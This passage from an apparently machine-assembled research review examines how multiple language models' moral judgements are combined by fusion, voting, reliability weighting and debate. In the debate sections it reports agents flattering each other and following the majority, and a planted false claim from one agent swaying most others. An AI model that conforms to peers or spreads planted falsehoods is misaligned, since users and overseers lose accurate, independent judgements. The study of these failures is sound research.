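Removing both the cutting into units and the ranking, and having GPT-4.1 nano merge the five whole answers directly, gave a score of 0.8621.

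Selecting the top pair raises the score by 0.0271 over a random pair, and about two thirds of that gain appears after one layer. The cutting matters nearly as much as the selection, since even a random pair scores 0.0206 higher than the merged whole answers. A random pair also beats the best single agent, which affects how to read the comparisons with earlier systems. The final merging adds only 0.0023, so its main benefit is probably a smoother reply.

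Using two pairs lowers the score in every version. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra claims add noise because the corpus's reference answers are short and need few claims. This is plausible, but it also means the test penalises a fuller answer even when a user would want one.

The ablation doesn't show that fusing five systems is better than using one, because random choice is a weak baseline. A stronger test would rank the pairs by one column of the classifier, such as care, and use the top pair. If that scored close to 0.90, most of the performance would be due to the classifier rather than the fusion.

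All these results rest on one automatic measure, BERTScore. In March, Wu and colleagues also reported ROUGE-L, but the August paper omits it. The paper lists the reliance on one measure as a limitation. It also acknowledges that there was no human evaluation, so nobody has checked whether people find the multilayer replies morally better than the single-layer ones, or notice any difference.

### Fusing classifiers instead of moral agents

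Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment on the commonsense part of ETHICS. The five base systems are ordinary classifiers trained on the same task. Three (a linear support vector machine, XGBoost and a random forest) use weighted word counts, and the other two (RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large) are fine-tuned language models. The experiment has no moral agents, moral foundations or moral units, so it tests whether layered fusion improves moral verdicts, not whether it can reconcile different values.

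| Layer | Best single system | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8970 | 0.9331 |
| 2 | 0.8988 | 0.9243 |
| 3 (final) | 0.9166 | 0.9220 |

The first layer brings a large gain in accuracy. DeBERTa-large is right 89.7% of the time alone and 93.3% when its scores are averaged with those of XGBoost and the random forest. The word-count classifiers evidently make different mistakes from the language model, which is when fusion should help.

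Adding layers then raises the error rate from 6.7% at the first layer to 7.8% at the third, where the process stops. Wu and colleagues take 0.9220 as the final result and present it as evidence that the method works, because it exceeds the 0.9040 that the ETHICS paper reported for RoBERTa-large in 2020. This comparison supports fusion in general but gives no reason to use more than one layer. At every layer, the best combination used scores rather than ranks, even though the score curves of the word-count classifiers and the language models were far apart at the first layer.

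The table also shows that selecting for diversity alone can discard the best combination. The best candidate for the second layer had an accuracy of 0.9331, but the reduction step removed it, and the best system that entered the layer had an accuracy of 0.8988. The same thing happened after the first layer for questions 822 and 2835.

The reduction step also dropped the best combinations in the eye-movement study, where Wu and colleagues used the same reduction rule and threshold. The best classifiers had 63 correct among their top 70 predictions and the best first-layer combinations had 64, but the best systems that entered the second layer had 63. Fusing those systems raised the best result to 65, so a later layer can recover what the reduction step loses. That did not happen on ETHICS. The 2019 rule, which ranks systems by performance as well as diversity, would have given the 0.9331 combination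 a much better chance of being kept.

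## Voting on verdicts and weighting the voters

Each classifier in the ETHICS experiment could have cast one vote for "wrong" or "not wrong" instead of contributing a score to an average. A majority vote needs no training, no shared scale and no reference answer. How much it helps depends on how often the voters make the same mistake, and several recent studies have measured this for language models.

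### When a majority beats its members

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the chance that a majority is right when $M$ voters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability $p$:

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

In the earlier case of five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more join. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

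Suppose instead that the voters tend to fail on the same questions. In each row below, every voter is right on 70% of questions, and only the pattern of errors differs.

| Pattern of errors | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| Independent on every question | 84% |
| Right 85% of the time on 80 ordinary questions, 10% on 20 misleading ones | 78% |
| All wrong on the same 30 questions | 70% |
| Always right on 60 easy questions, right 25% of the time on 40 misleading ones | 64% |

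In the second row, adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because the majority gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. In the last row, the majority does worse than a single voter, who gets a quarter of the misleading questions right.

The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why extra voters stop helping. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is $\rho$, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with only

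$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. In the second row $\rho$ is 0.43, so the five voters are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

Shared errors also make a stricter voting rule less effective. A designer who thinks it worse to approve a wrong act than to condemn a harmless one might require four "acceptable" votes out of five. This cuts wrongful approvals from 16% to 3% when errors are independent, but only from 22% to 19% with the errors in the second row. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore fits a model of correlated errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose the threshold.

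### How often language models err together

The largest measurements of shared errors come from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make its votes less independent.

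*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less, giving 5.8 effective votes on the same data.

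In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But voting can help even when the voters share an underlying model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers, built on one model, that used different inputs to sort speakers at city council meetings. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

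For moral questions, the overlap can be worked out from figures in Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave two-way verdicts on 500 items from ETHICS, which three people per item also judged. Each model departed from the human majority on about 11.4% of items, and any two models disagreed with each other on 8.8%. Two models disagree on a two-way question exactly when one departs from the human majority and the other does not. If $b$ is the share of items on which both depart, then

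$$0.114 + 0.114 - 2b = 0.088,$$

so $b$ is about 7%. Independent errors would give 1.3%. The implied correlation is about 0.56, higher than Kohli found, and makes three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. Some of this overlap may come from the human side, though. With only three annotators per item, some majority labels will be flukes, and good models would all depart from those together.

The models' moral leanings overlap as well. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models choose among options representing the moral foundations. All four families chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. A panel drawn from them would therefore give little weight to sanctity or loyalty, however many models it had.

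Models still disagree on some moral questions. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on survey topics such as divorce and abortion in different countries. In 70% of the conflicts, the models split into two camps, typically one permissive and one restrictive. A majority vote gave a clear result in 89% of conflicts, but the larger camp's answer was not necessarily closer to what people in that country think.

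Votes can be weighted so that better voters count for more. Talebirad and colleagues weighted each model by its confidence but found no significant benefit in their tests on photographs. Models can be confident in mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong answers to science questions, each usually gave that answer consistently when asked again, although the sample was small. Kohli tried weighting by accuracy and also Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct labels. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

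### Estimating each model's reliability

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, extend the 1979 approach to graded moral scores. They took 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and had GPT-4o-mini shorten each to at most 150 tokens. They then had several language models score the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (morally acceptable) under five headings from ETHICS: justice, virtue, deontology (following rules and duties), utilitarianism (producing the greatest total benefit) and commonsense morality. They prompted the models to estimate how likely the public would be to see the behaviour as moral, so the scores mix each theory's verdict with a guess at popular opinion.

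The method assumes that every case, meaning one dilemma under one theory, has a hidden label: acceptable (1) or not (0). Each model $m$ has a typical score for each label, with mean $\mu_{m,1}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{m,1}$ for acceptable cases, and $\mu_{m,0}$ and $\sigma_{m,0}$ for the rest. Its scores follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled so that the area between them is 1:

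$$f_{m,1}(a) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_{m,1}, \sigma_{m,1}^2)}{\Phi_{m,1}(1) - \Phi_{m,1}(0)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the ordinary bell curve and $\Phi_{m,1}(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. The curve $f_{m,0}$ has the same form.

Nobody knows the labels or the curves at the start, so Yuan and colleagues estimate both with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step takes the current curves as given and calculates the probability $\gamma_c$ that case $c$ is acceptable:

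$$\gamma_c = \frac{\prod_m f_{m,1}(a_{m,c})}{\prod_m f_{m,1}(a_{m,c}) + \prod_m f_{m,0}(a_{m,c})}.$$

This version treats the two labels as equally likely in advance, as the researchers do. The M-step then takes the probabilities as given and updates each model's curves, counting every case in proportion to its probability:

$$\mu_{m,1} = \frac{\sum_c \gamma_c\, a_{m,c}}{\sum_c \gamma_c}, \qquad \sigma_{m,1}^2 = \frac{\sum_c \gamma_c\,(a_{m,c}-\mu_{m,1})^2}{\sum_c \gamma_c}.$$

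The curves for unacceptable cases use $1-\gamma_c$ as the weight. The means start at 0.8 and 0.2, and the steps repeat until the values settle. The final $\gamma_c$ is the consensus probability, and a case counts as acceptable if this probability exceeds 0.5.

(The update formulas are exact only for an uncut bell curve. This matters little here, since less than 5% of the area of any fitted curve in the main experiment lies outside the range from 0 to 1.)

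### One dilemma, worked through

Suppose the user in the shop case has reported her friend and asks whether that was acceptable on utilitarian grounds. Yuan and colleagues fitted the means and deviations below for their first group of four models, but the scores are invented.

| Model | Acceptable: mean (deviation) | Not acceptable: mean (deviation) | Score | $f_1$ | $f_0$ | $f_1/f_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
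| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 (0.143) | 0.373 (0.127) | 0.45 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.658 (0.129) | 0.418 (0.140) | 0.60 | 2.81 | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 (0.147) | 0.274 (0.159) | 0.45 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.529 (0.158) | 0.401 (0.135) | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.77 | 0.81 |

Three of the four scores are below 0.5, so a majority vote gives "not acceptable". The mean score, 0.49, gives the same verdict. But the four ratios multiply to 2.13, so the consensus probability is 2.13/3.13, or 0.68, and the method's verdict is "acceptable".

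The difference arises because the method interprets each score on that model's own scale. GPT-3.5 usually gives about 0.27 to behaviour in the unacceptable group, so its score of 0.45 is evidence that the behaviour is acceptable. The same score from Claude or Llama2-13B is weak evidence that the behaviour is unacceptable. This solves the problem that one agent's 6 may not mean the same as another's, provided that the models' scores fall into two groups that match the two labels.

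That is a strong assumption. Yuan and colleagues expected means near 1 and 0, but the fitted means for acceptable cases lie between 0.53 and 0.66. "Acceptable" here means the group of cases that the models score somewhat higher, and only the models' scores determine where that group begins. The method also fits one pair of curves per model across all five theories, so a model that is reliable on justice but poor on deontology gets the same influence on both.

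Multiplying the densities also assumes that the models' errors are independent once the label is known. If a second copy of GPT-4o-mini joined the panel above and also scored the case 0.60, the product would rise to 4.87 and the consensus probability to 0.83, even though the copy adds no information. Different models duplicate each other only partly, but with errors as correlated as those in the previous section, many of the consensus probabilities are probably too close to 0 or 1.

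### A random voter and a retrained one

These cases have no answer key, so Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model, Random01, that scores every case 0 or 1 at random. They measured each voter's F1 against the group's verdict. A plain average fails this test badly because the real models' scores cluster around the middle. With four real models, Random01 decides the verdict whenever their average lies between 0.375 and 0.625.

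| F1 against the group's verdict on justice | Average, without Random01 | Average, with Random01 | EM, without Random01 | EM, with Random01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.93 | 74.52 | 88.73 | 88.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.09 | 66.34 | 75.78 | 75.73 |
| Random01 | – | 80.85 | – | 55.64 |

Under averaging, the random voter, Random01, agrees with the group more than any real model does. The EM method gives it almost no influence, because its scores look the same for both labels and its ratio stays close to 1. This is an advantage over averaging, but a random voter is an easy test. A majority vote of five would also limit it to breaking ties, though Yuan and colleagues did not test one. Several models that share a bias would be harder to handle, because the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

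In the second test, Yuan and colleagues retrained Llama2-13B, which disagreed with the group. Its F1 was only 37.68 on deontology and 41.55 on utilitarianism. They copied the tokens that spell each theory's name and trained only the copies' vectors and a small output layer. Training pulled the model's predictions towards the consensus probabilities, with a penalty if the new vectors moved far from the old ones. F1 rose to 58.96 on deontology and 49.76 on utilitarianism. The researchers take this as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge.

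The low starting score partly reflects how Yuan and colleagues count verdicts. They treat a model's own score as "acceptable" only if it is above 0.5, but Llama2-13B's scores for acceptable cases average 0.529, so over 40% of them probably fall below the threshold. Many also seem to be exactly 0.5. When the researchers count a score of exactly 0.5 as acceptable, the model's F1 on deontology is 56.63 before retraining, almost as high as the retrained score under the stricter rule. Retraining raises it to 68.12, a gain of 11 points instead of 21.

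These F1 scores are also partly circular, because each model is compared with a consensus that it helped to form. An influential model will agree with the consensus partly because it shaped it. Retraining makes this worse, since the researchers recalculate the consensus with Llama2-13B's new scores before measuring its F1 again. Some of the gain may therefore come from the consensus moving towards Llama2-13B, and on deontology the F1 of the other three models fell slightly. Scoring each model against a consensus of the others would avoid the problem. GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest F1 on four of the five theories, also wrote the summaries that every model read.

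The results were weaker with different groups of voters. After the researchers added a fifth model, Moonshot, retraining raised Llama2-13B's F1 on deontology by only 6 points. In a group of four Llama models, they retrained Llama2-7B, and its F1 fell from 39.82 to 37.89 on deontology and from 43.08 to 39.05 on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues blame the weak agreement within the group and write that their method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". This description seems too generous, because the EM steps still produced a consensus probability for every case. The warning sign was the fall in F1 after retraining, which someone using only the aggregator would not see.

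In the most informative check, a small one in the appendix, people recruited online judged 400 of the dilemmas. The consensus matched their verdicts 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the dilemmas that people found totally moral or totally immoral, the match rose to 68% and 78%. Ordinary people may not apply these theories well, so a low match doesn't show that the consensus is wrong, but it gives little reason to trust the consensus either. Yuan and colleagues don't report how well any single model matched the same people, so it's unclear whether the weighting helped.

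### Weighting moral theories by credence

Another approach takes the weights from how plausible each moral theory is, not from how the voters behave. Philosophers call the amount of belief a person has in a theory their credence in it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) multiplies each theory's rating of an option by the credence in that theory, then adds the results:

$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(A).$$

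Here $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$, or how strongly $T_i$ favours it. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that mildly favours reporting the friend and 40% in a theory that strongly opposes it.

| | Credence | Report | Do not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4.0 | 6.6 |

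A vote weighted by credence favours reporting by 0.6 to 0.4. MEC favours not reporting, because much more is at stake if Theory 2 is true. This sensitivity to stakes is the main attraction of MEC, but it requires both theories to measure choiceworthiness in the same units, and there is no obvious way to convert between, say, happiness and broken duties.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built what they describe as the first working version. They follow a 2017 proposal by Kyle Bogosian, which divides each theory's ratings by their standard deviation so that every theory has equal influence. If a theory only ranks the options, a version of the Borda count first converts its ranking into scores. Bogosian meant the standard deviation to come from a broad, representative set of actions, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and used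 only the options being compared.

That shortcut removes the difference in stakes when there are only two options. The standard deviation of two ratings is half the distance between them, so dividing by it leaves every theory's ratings exactly 2 apart. In the example, Theory 1's ratings become 12 and 10, and Theory 2's become 0.25 and 2.25. Reporting now wins by 7.3 to 6.9, as it did in the weighted vote. With three equally weighted theories and two options, this version of MEC gives the same verdict as a majority vote.

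Takeshita and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the language model DeBERTa on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS. They gave the theories equal credence because a 2020 survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), deontology and virtue ethics. They tested the system on the short items in the commonsense part of ETHICS.

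| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontology model | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism model | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics model | 77.1% |
| MEC | 82.3% |

Three independent voters with these accuracies would reach 84.5% by majority vote, so the combination gets about 70% of the gain that independence would bring. This comparison is rough because these items ask about single acts, and Takeshita and colleagues do not explain how they normalised a single rating. The combination gets much more of that gain than Kohli's panel did, probably because each model learned a different task from different data, whereas large chat models are all trained to answer the same kinds of question well.

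The agents represent their theories only loosely. Crowdworkers without special training wrote the data, and the utilitarianism part covers the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected. The virtue model picks the most probable character trait for an act and rates the act by how positive that word sounds. So the gain shows that three different views of an act predict common moral opinion better than one. It provides little evidence about whether moral theories should be weighted by credence, which the experiment couldn't test because it used equal credences.

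In a second test, three doctoral students in philosophy compared MEC with Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of everyday moral judgements. MEC's answers matched the students' judgements on 14 of 16 pairs of acts, and Delphi's answers matched them on 13, which is no real difference. All three students said that neither system would help an expert, and two said that neither would help a non-expert, because neither gives reasons. A final verdict or ranking doesn't show the considerations behind each vote, however carefully the designer sets the weights.

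### A council that keeps the split

A panel can also report how its votes divide without choosing a single verdict, as Russo and colleagues' "model council" does. Each of the council's verdicts on a dilemma comes from one of ten models, chosen at random. The score is again the distance between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts, so lower is better. It doesn't measure how often the council picks the majority's verdict.

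The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. The table shows the average distance at two temperatures, and the row for the average member is calculated from the ten individual results.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model council | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 (best single model) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Average of the ten members | 0.35 | 0.29 |

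The council beats its average member largely because of how averages work. Its expected share of "acceptable" verdicts is the average of its members' shares, and an average can't be further from a target than its members are on average. The council's lead over its best member is more informative, and it is 0.01 at one setting and zero at the other. Russo and colleagues call the council the best of their baselines, which is true at temperature 1, but asking o1 repeatedly could give nearly the same result.

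The council's distance of 0.22 is only slightly better than the 0.25 or so that two simple strategies would achieve. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly from those that split people 50–50 to those on which everyone agrees, so the majority side has about 75% of the human verdicts on average. A system that always gave the majority verdict would therefore have an average distance of about 0.25. A system that called every act acceptable exactly half the time would also average about 0.25.

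Human data helped far more than pooling models did. Russo and colleagues also prompted models with sets of values sampled in proportion to how often commenters had mentioned them on similar topics, which reduced the distance to 0.08. The proportions came from comments on the same collection of dilemmas, so the gain might be smaller on new dilemmas.

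## Agreement reached through discussion

Unlike voting, discussion lets agents learn from one another's answers, but it also shows them which answer has the most support. An agent may therefore change its answer because of a better argument or just because more agents support another one.

### How a debate reaches a decision

Debates among language models usually have five steps, which researchers fill in differently:

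1. Each agent answers alone. Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had five different models vote privately on 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and give their reasons.
2. The agents read one another's answers. In most designs every agent sees everything. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, also arranged agents in a chain, where each one reads only its neighbours' messages. Erisken and colleagues tested a star, where agents learn about the others only through a supervisor model.
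3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. The prompt usually tells it to change only if the arguments justify doing so.
4. The discussion stops. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, ran a fixed six rounds. Todorov and colleagues stopped when all five agents agreed, or after five rounds.
5. The system takes a final answer. This can be a unanimous verdict, a majority vote or an average of the last ratings. Abrar (2025), in *CogniAlign*, gives the whole discussion to another model, the arbiter, which writes a conclusion.

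Some studies do not collect each agent's private answer before the discussion. In Keshmirian and colleagues' groups, agents speak in turn, so everyone except the first speaker has already read another view. The researchers compare these groups with separate runs of lone agents, which shows whether groups answer differently from individuals, but not what each member would have said before reading the others' views.

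The method for choosing the final answer can matter as much as the discussion. Suppose that in the shop case, after discussion, four agents favour reporting the friend and the loyalty agent still objects. A majority vote gives "report", a unanimity rule gives no answer, and an arbiter might write the conditional plan. A unanimity rule also puts pressure on the loyalty agent, because the discussion continues until an agent gives way or the rounds run out.

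*Voting or Consensus?*, a 2025 paper by Kaesberg and colleagues, compares decision rules. As Todorov and colleagues summarise it, voting tended to do better on reasoning tasks and consensus on knowledge tasks, while overly long discussions could reduce accuracy. These tasks had correct answers and were not moral questions. Consensus may suit knowledge tasks because an agent that knows a fact can tell the others, but it is less clear what an agent with a different value can tell them.

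### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian and colleagues asked whether discussion changes how models judge harmful acts that benefit more people than they harm. They tested six models, each alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself. After discussion, each copy privately rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Agents in groups were more accepting of personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, than lone agents were. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high. For example, if a lone agent gave a rating of 5 or more 30% of the time, a group member would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings of impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly. All six models became more accepting of personal harm in groups. Gemma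 3 shifted the most, and GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

Majority influence can't explain all of this, because pairs shifted at least as much as groups of three, and a pair that disagrees has no majority. The paper's sample discussion suggests another cause. Two agents discuss a scenario in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. Their ratings of how acceptable it is to hand over one child rise from 2 to 5, one point with each message, and then stay at 5.

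When the first agent gave its rating of 2, it had already pointed out that the parent acts under duress. In later messages, the agents repeat this point, praise each other's thoughtfulness and add that the choice shows "moral resilience", which is more a flattering description than a new reason. Each agent seems to treat the other's slightly higher rating as permission to go higher still. This is only one discussion, but the agents seem to be accommodating each other more than persuading each other.

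The experiment also lacks a control in which a lone agent reconsiders its answer six times. A lone agent currently answers once, while a group member gives its rating after six rounds of argument. The control would show how much of the shift depends on discussion with other agents.

It is also unclear which attitude changed. Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which scores impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. They write that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, but in their results table, five of the six models scored lower on it in groups, and five of six scored higher on instrumental harm. If the signs in the table are reversed, the table matches the text on impartial beneficence, but most groups then became less willing to accept harm on this scale, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. The shift on personal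 dilemmas is therefore better supported than any explanation of it.

Human groups also tend to accept more harm for a greater good than individuals do. A designer who wants models to answer like individual people would therefore count their shift as misalignment, while one who wants them to answer like a human committee might not.

Erisken and colleagues had groups of six agents rate the statements of the Greatest Good Benchmark over four rounds. Ratings often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the agents encouraged one another to take stronger positions. This tendency would make a group that begins mildly opposed to a harmful act more opposed, whereas the shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found would make it less opposed. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, so a designer can't safely assume that either pattern will appear in a new system.

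Discussion also left the models sensitive to wording. Reversing the statements changed the groups' scores substantially, as it had with single models. This is unsurprising, since every agent in a group reads the same wording.

### Joining the larger side

Private first votes show which models change their positions during discussion. In the experiment by Todorov and colleagues, the five models agreed from the start on 364 of the 1,000 dilemmas. They reached agreement on another 583 through discussion and never agreed on the remaining 53.

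Starting in the minority was the strongest predictor of a changed vote. It multiplied the odds of changing by about 27, after the researchers allowed for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments. If an agent in the majority had a 2% chance of changing its vote, the same agent in the minority would have about a 35% chance.

We would expect this if agents simply followed the majority, but it doesn't prove that they do. Four agents produce more arguments than one, and a good argument may have persuaded most of the agents before the discussion began. The procedure also aims at unanimity, which normally requires the smaller side to change its judgement. A cleaner test would show some agents only the votes and others only the reasons. If the votes alone caused nearly as many changes, the arguments would be having little effect.

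Longer arguments also went with more vote changes, but the regression uses an average word count, and an agent that changes its vote may just write more to explain itself. Some of the underlying figures also conflict. If 583 split votes became unanimous, at least 583 first votes must have differed from the final decision, but the table comparing each model's first votes with the group's decisions implies only 426. The direction of the minority effect is plausible, but its exact size is doubtful.

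Erisken and colleagues used a model judge to label agents' stated reasons. The judge found peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 42.7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages may not apply to current models. The judge can detect peer pressure only when an agent states it as a reason, so Gemini may have resisted the group, or it may have followed the group and given a different reason.

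A supervisor that tried to bring the agents to one answer made little difference. The share was 28.5% in a star with this supervisor and 30.7% in mixed groups that talked freely. It rose to 43.9% when the supervisor was instructed to talk the agents out of their first answers, but that supervisor also had to make them converge on a new answer, so some increase in conformity was part of its task. Even for the free discussions, Erisken and colleagues had chosen a prompt that led most groups to agree within four rounds. Their results are therefore better evidence of how agents explain their agreement than of how often agents would agree under other instructions.

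The content of one agent's message can outweigh the majority position, even when that content is false. In a test on questions about news stories, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false claim and a position opposed to that of the other agents, who had true but partial information. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and in the worst setting 82.4% of the other agents switched to the lone agent's position. GPT-4.1, which played all the agents, recognised every false claim when it had the full article.

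### Further from people, or only less divided

Todorov and colleagues also measured whether discussion brought the models' choices closer to those of Moral Machine visitors. For each attribute of a dilemma, they calculated how much it changes a character's chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a choice between humans and animals, a value of 0.6 means that the humans survive 80% of the time. The distance from people is the average gap between the models' values and the visitors' values over nine attributes.

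This distance was 0.209 for the models' pooled first votes and 0.315 for the decisions after discussion. The researchers conclude that debate replaced nuanced views with simple rules such as "always save humans". The values for that attribute support a weaker conclusion. In the table below, the figures for people, the pooled votes and the decisions after discussion are calculated from the paper's tables, and the last row is an estimate.

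| | Preference for saving humans over animals |
|---|---|
| Moral Machine visitors | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3, first votes | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, first votes | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, first votes | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, first votes | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 Fast, first votes | 1.00 |
| All first votes pooled | 0.61 |
| Decisions after discussion | 0.97 |
| Majority of the first votes, without discussion | 0.93 |

The pooled votes come close to the human value partly because opposite errors cancel. Llama had only a weak preference for saving humans, while Grok saved them every time. A majority vote would also have removed most of this spread. If the five models voted independently with the preferences shown, their majority would save the humans about 97% of the time, which gives the estimate of 0.93. Most of the change on this attribute could therefore have occurred without discussion.

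Todorov and colleagues compare the final decisions with all 5,000 first votes rather than with the majority verdicts those votes would have produced, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of reducing five votes to one. The difference between individual votes and a single verdict also mattered for the model council, which did fairly well because it reported how its votes were split.

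Comparing each model with its own first votes gives a smaller effect. The average distance of a single model from people rises from 0.277 to 0.313, about a third of the increase in the headline figures. Qwen3 accounts for all of this smaller rise, moving from the closest match to people (0.111) to the most distant (0.320). The other four models end up very slightly closer on average. Qwen3 was also in the minority most often, so its shift shows how a group can pull its best-aligned member away from people.

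Going by the values for one of the nine attributes, the models preferred to save pedestrians who were crossing illegally over those crossing legally, the reverse of what people chose. This may be an error in coding the attribute. Without it, the distances are 0.140 and 0.230, so the increase remains.

### Details that disappear

An agent can also change its answer because the conversation no longer mentions the details that supported the old one. To track this, Wan and colleagues took 710 stories from Scruples on which commenters disagreed. In one, a woman decides to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, although they have both paid for a trip abroad. GPT-5 split each story into about 12 short facts and marked about eight as critical to the verdict. Each agent received roughly half the facts and was assigned an answer to whether the story's author was wrong.

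After three rounds of discussion, many critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message. GPT-4.1 groups kept between 35% and 47% of the critical facts, depending on which agents could read whose messages, while groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents kept 77% or 78%. Interaction seems to cause much of the loss. On a second set of cases, built from news articles, the share of critical facts that GPT-4.1 groups kept fell by 68 percentage points through discussion, but by only 19 when each agent revised its own message without reading the others'.

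Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, up to 85 points, but those figures are hard to interpret. Their measure compares an agent's current facts with the ones it started with, so the score falls when the agent learns a new fact from another agent. An agent that kept all six of its facts and learned six more would score 50%, even though this is what a discussion should achieve.

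The prompt probably makes the loss worse. After its first message, each agent sees only the question, its own latest message and the latest messages from others, and it must reply in one paragraph. If every agent leaves out a fact in the same round, that fact is permanently lost. Keshmirian and colleagues repeat the scenario in every prompt, which might prevent much of the loss here, although an agent could still ignore a fact in its prompt.

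The lost facts may affect verdicts. Wan and colleagues tested agents on 100 Scruples cases on which people largely agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full story. After the agents discussed the cases, their majority verdict was wrong 19.2% of the time. The test could only reveal harm from discussion, because it excluded the cases that the single model got wrong, which a group might have corrected. The agents also began with partial facts and assigned positions, so the errors can't all be attributed to lost facts.

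When agents were assigned positions on the ethical stories, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly 66% to 76% of the time. The agents may be drifting back to the model's usual view as the assigned role wears off, rather than being swayed by a good argument or a majority. The match rates are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because Wan and colleagues do not correct for chance agreement. If the group and the lone model each answered "not wrong" in 75% of cases, they would match 62.5% of the time by chance.

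Telling the agents to be stubborn kept them more divided but hardly changed how many facts survived. Designers who preserve disagreement may therefore still need a separate way to preserve information.

### The case for discussion

The best evidence that debate can bring models' judgements closer to people's concerns cultural norms. According to Todorov and colleagues, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki and colleagues, 2025) found that combining the views of several models improved accuracy and made it more even across cultures, although Western biases remained. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so the result presumably applies to norms that most members of a culture share, not to questions that divide them.

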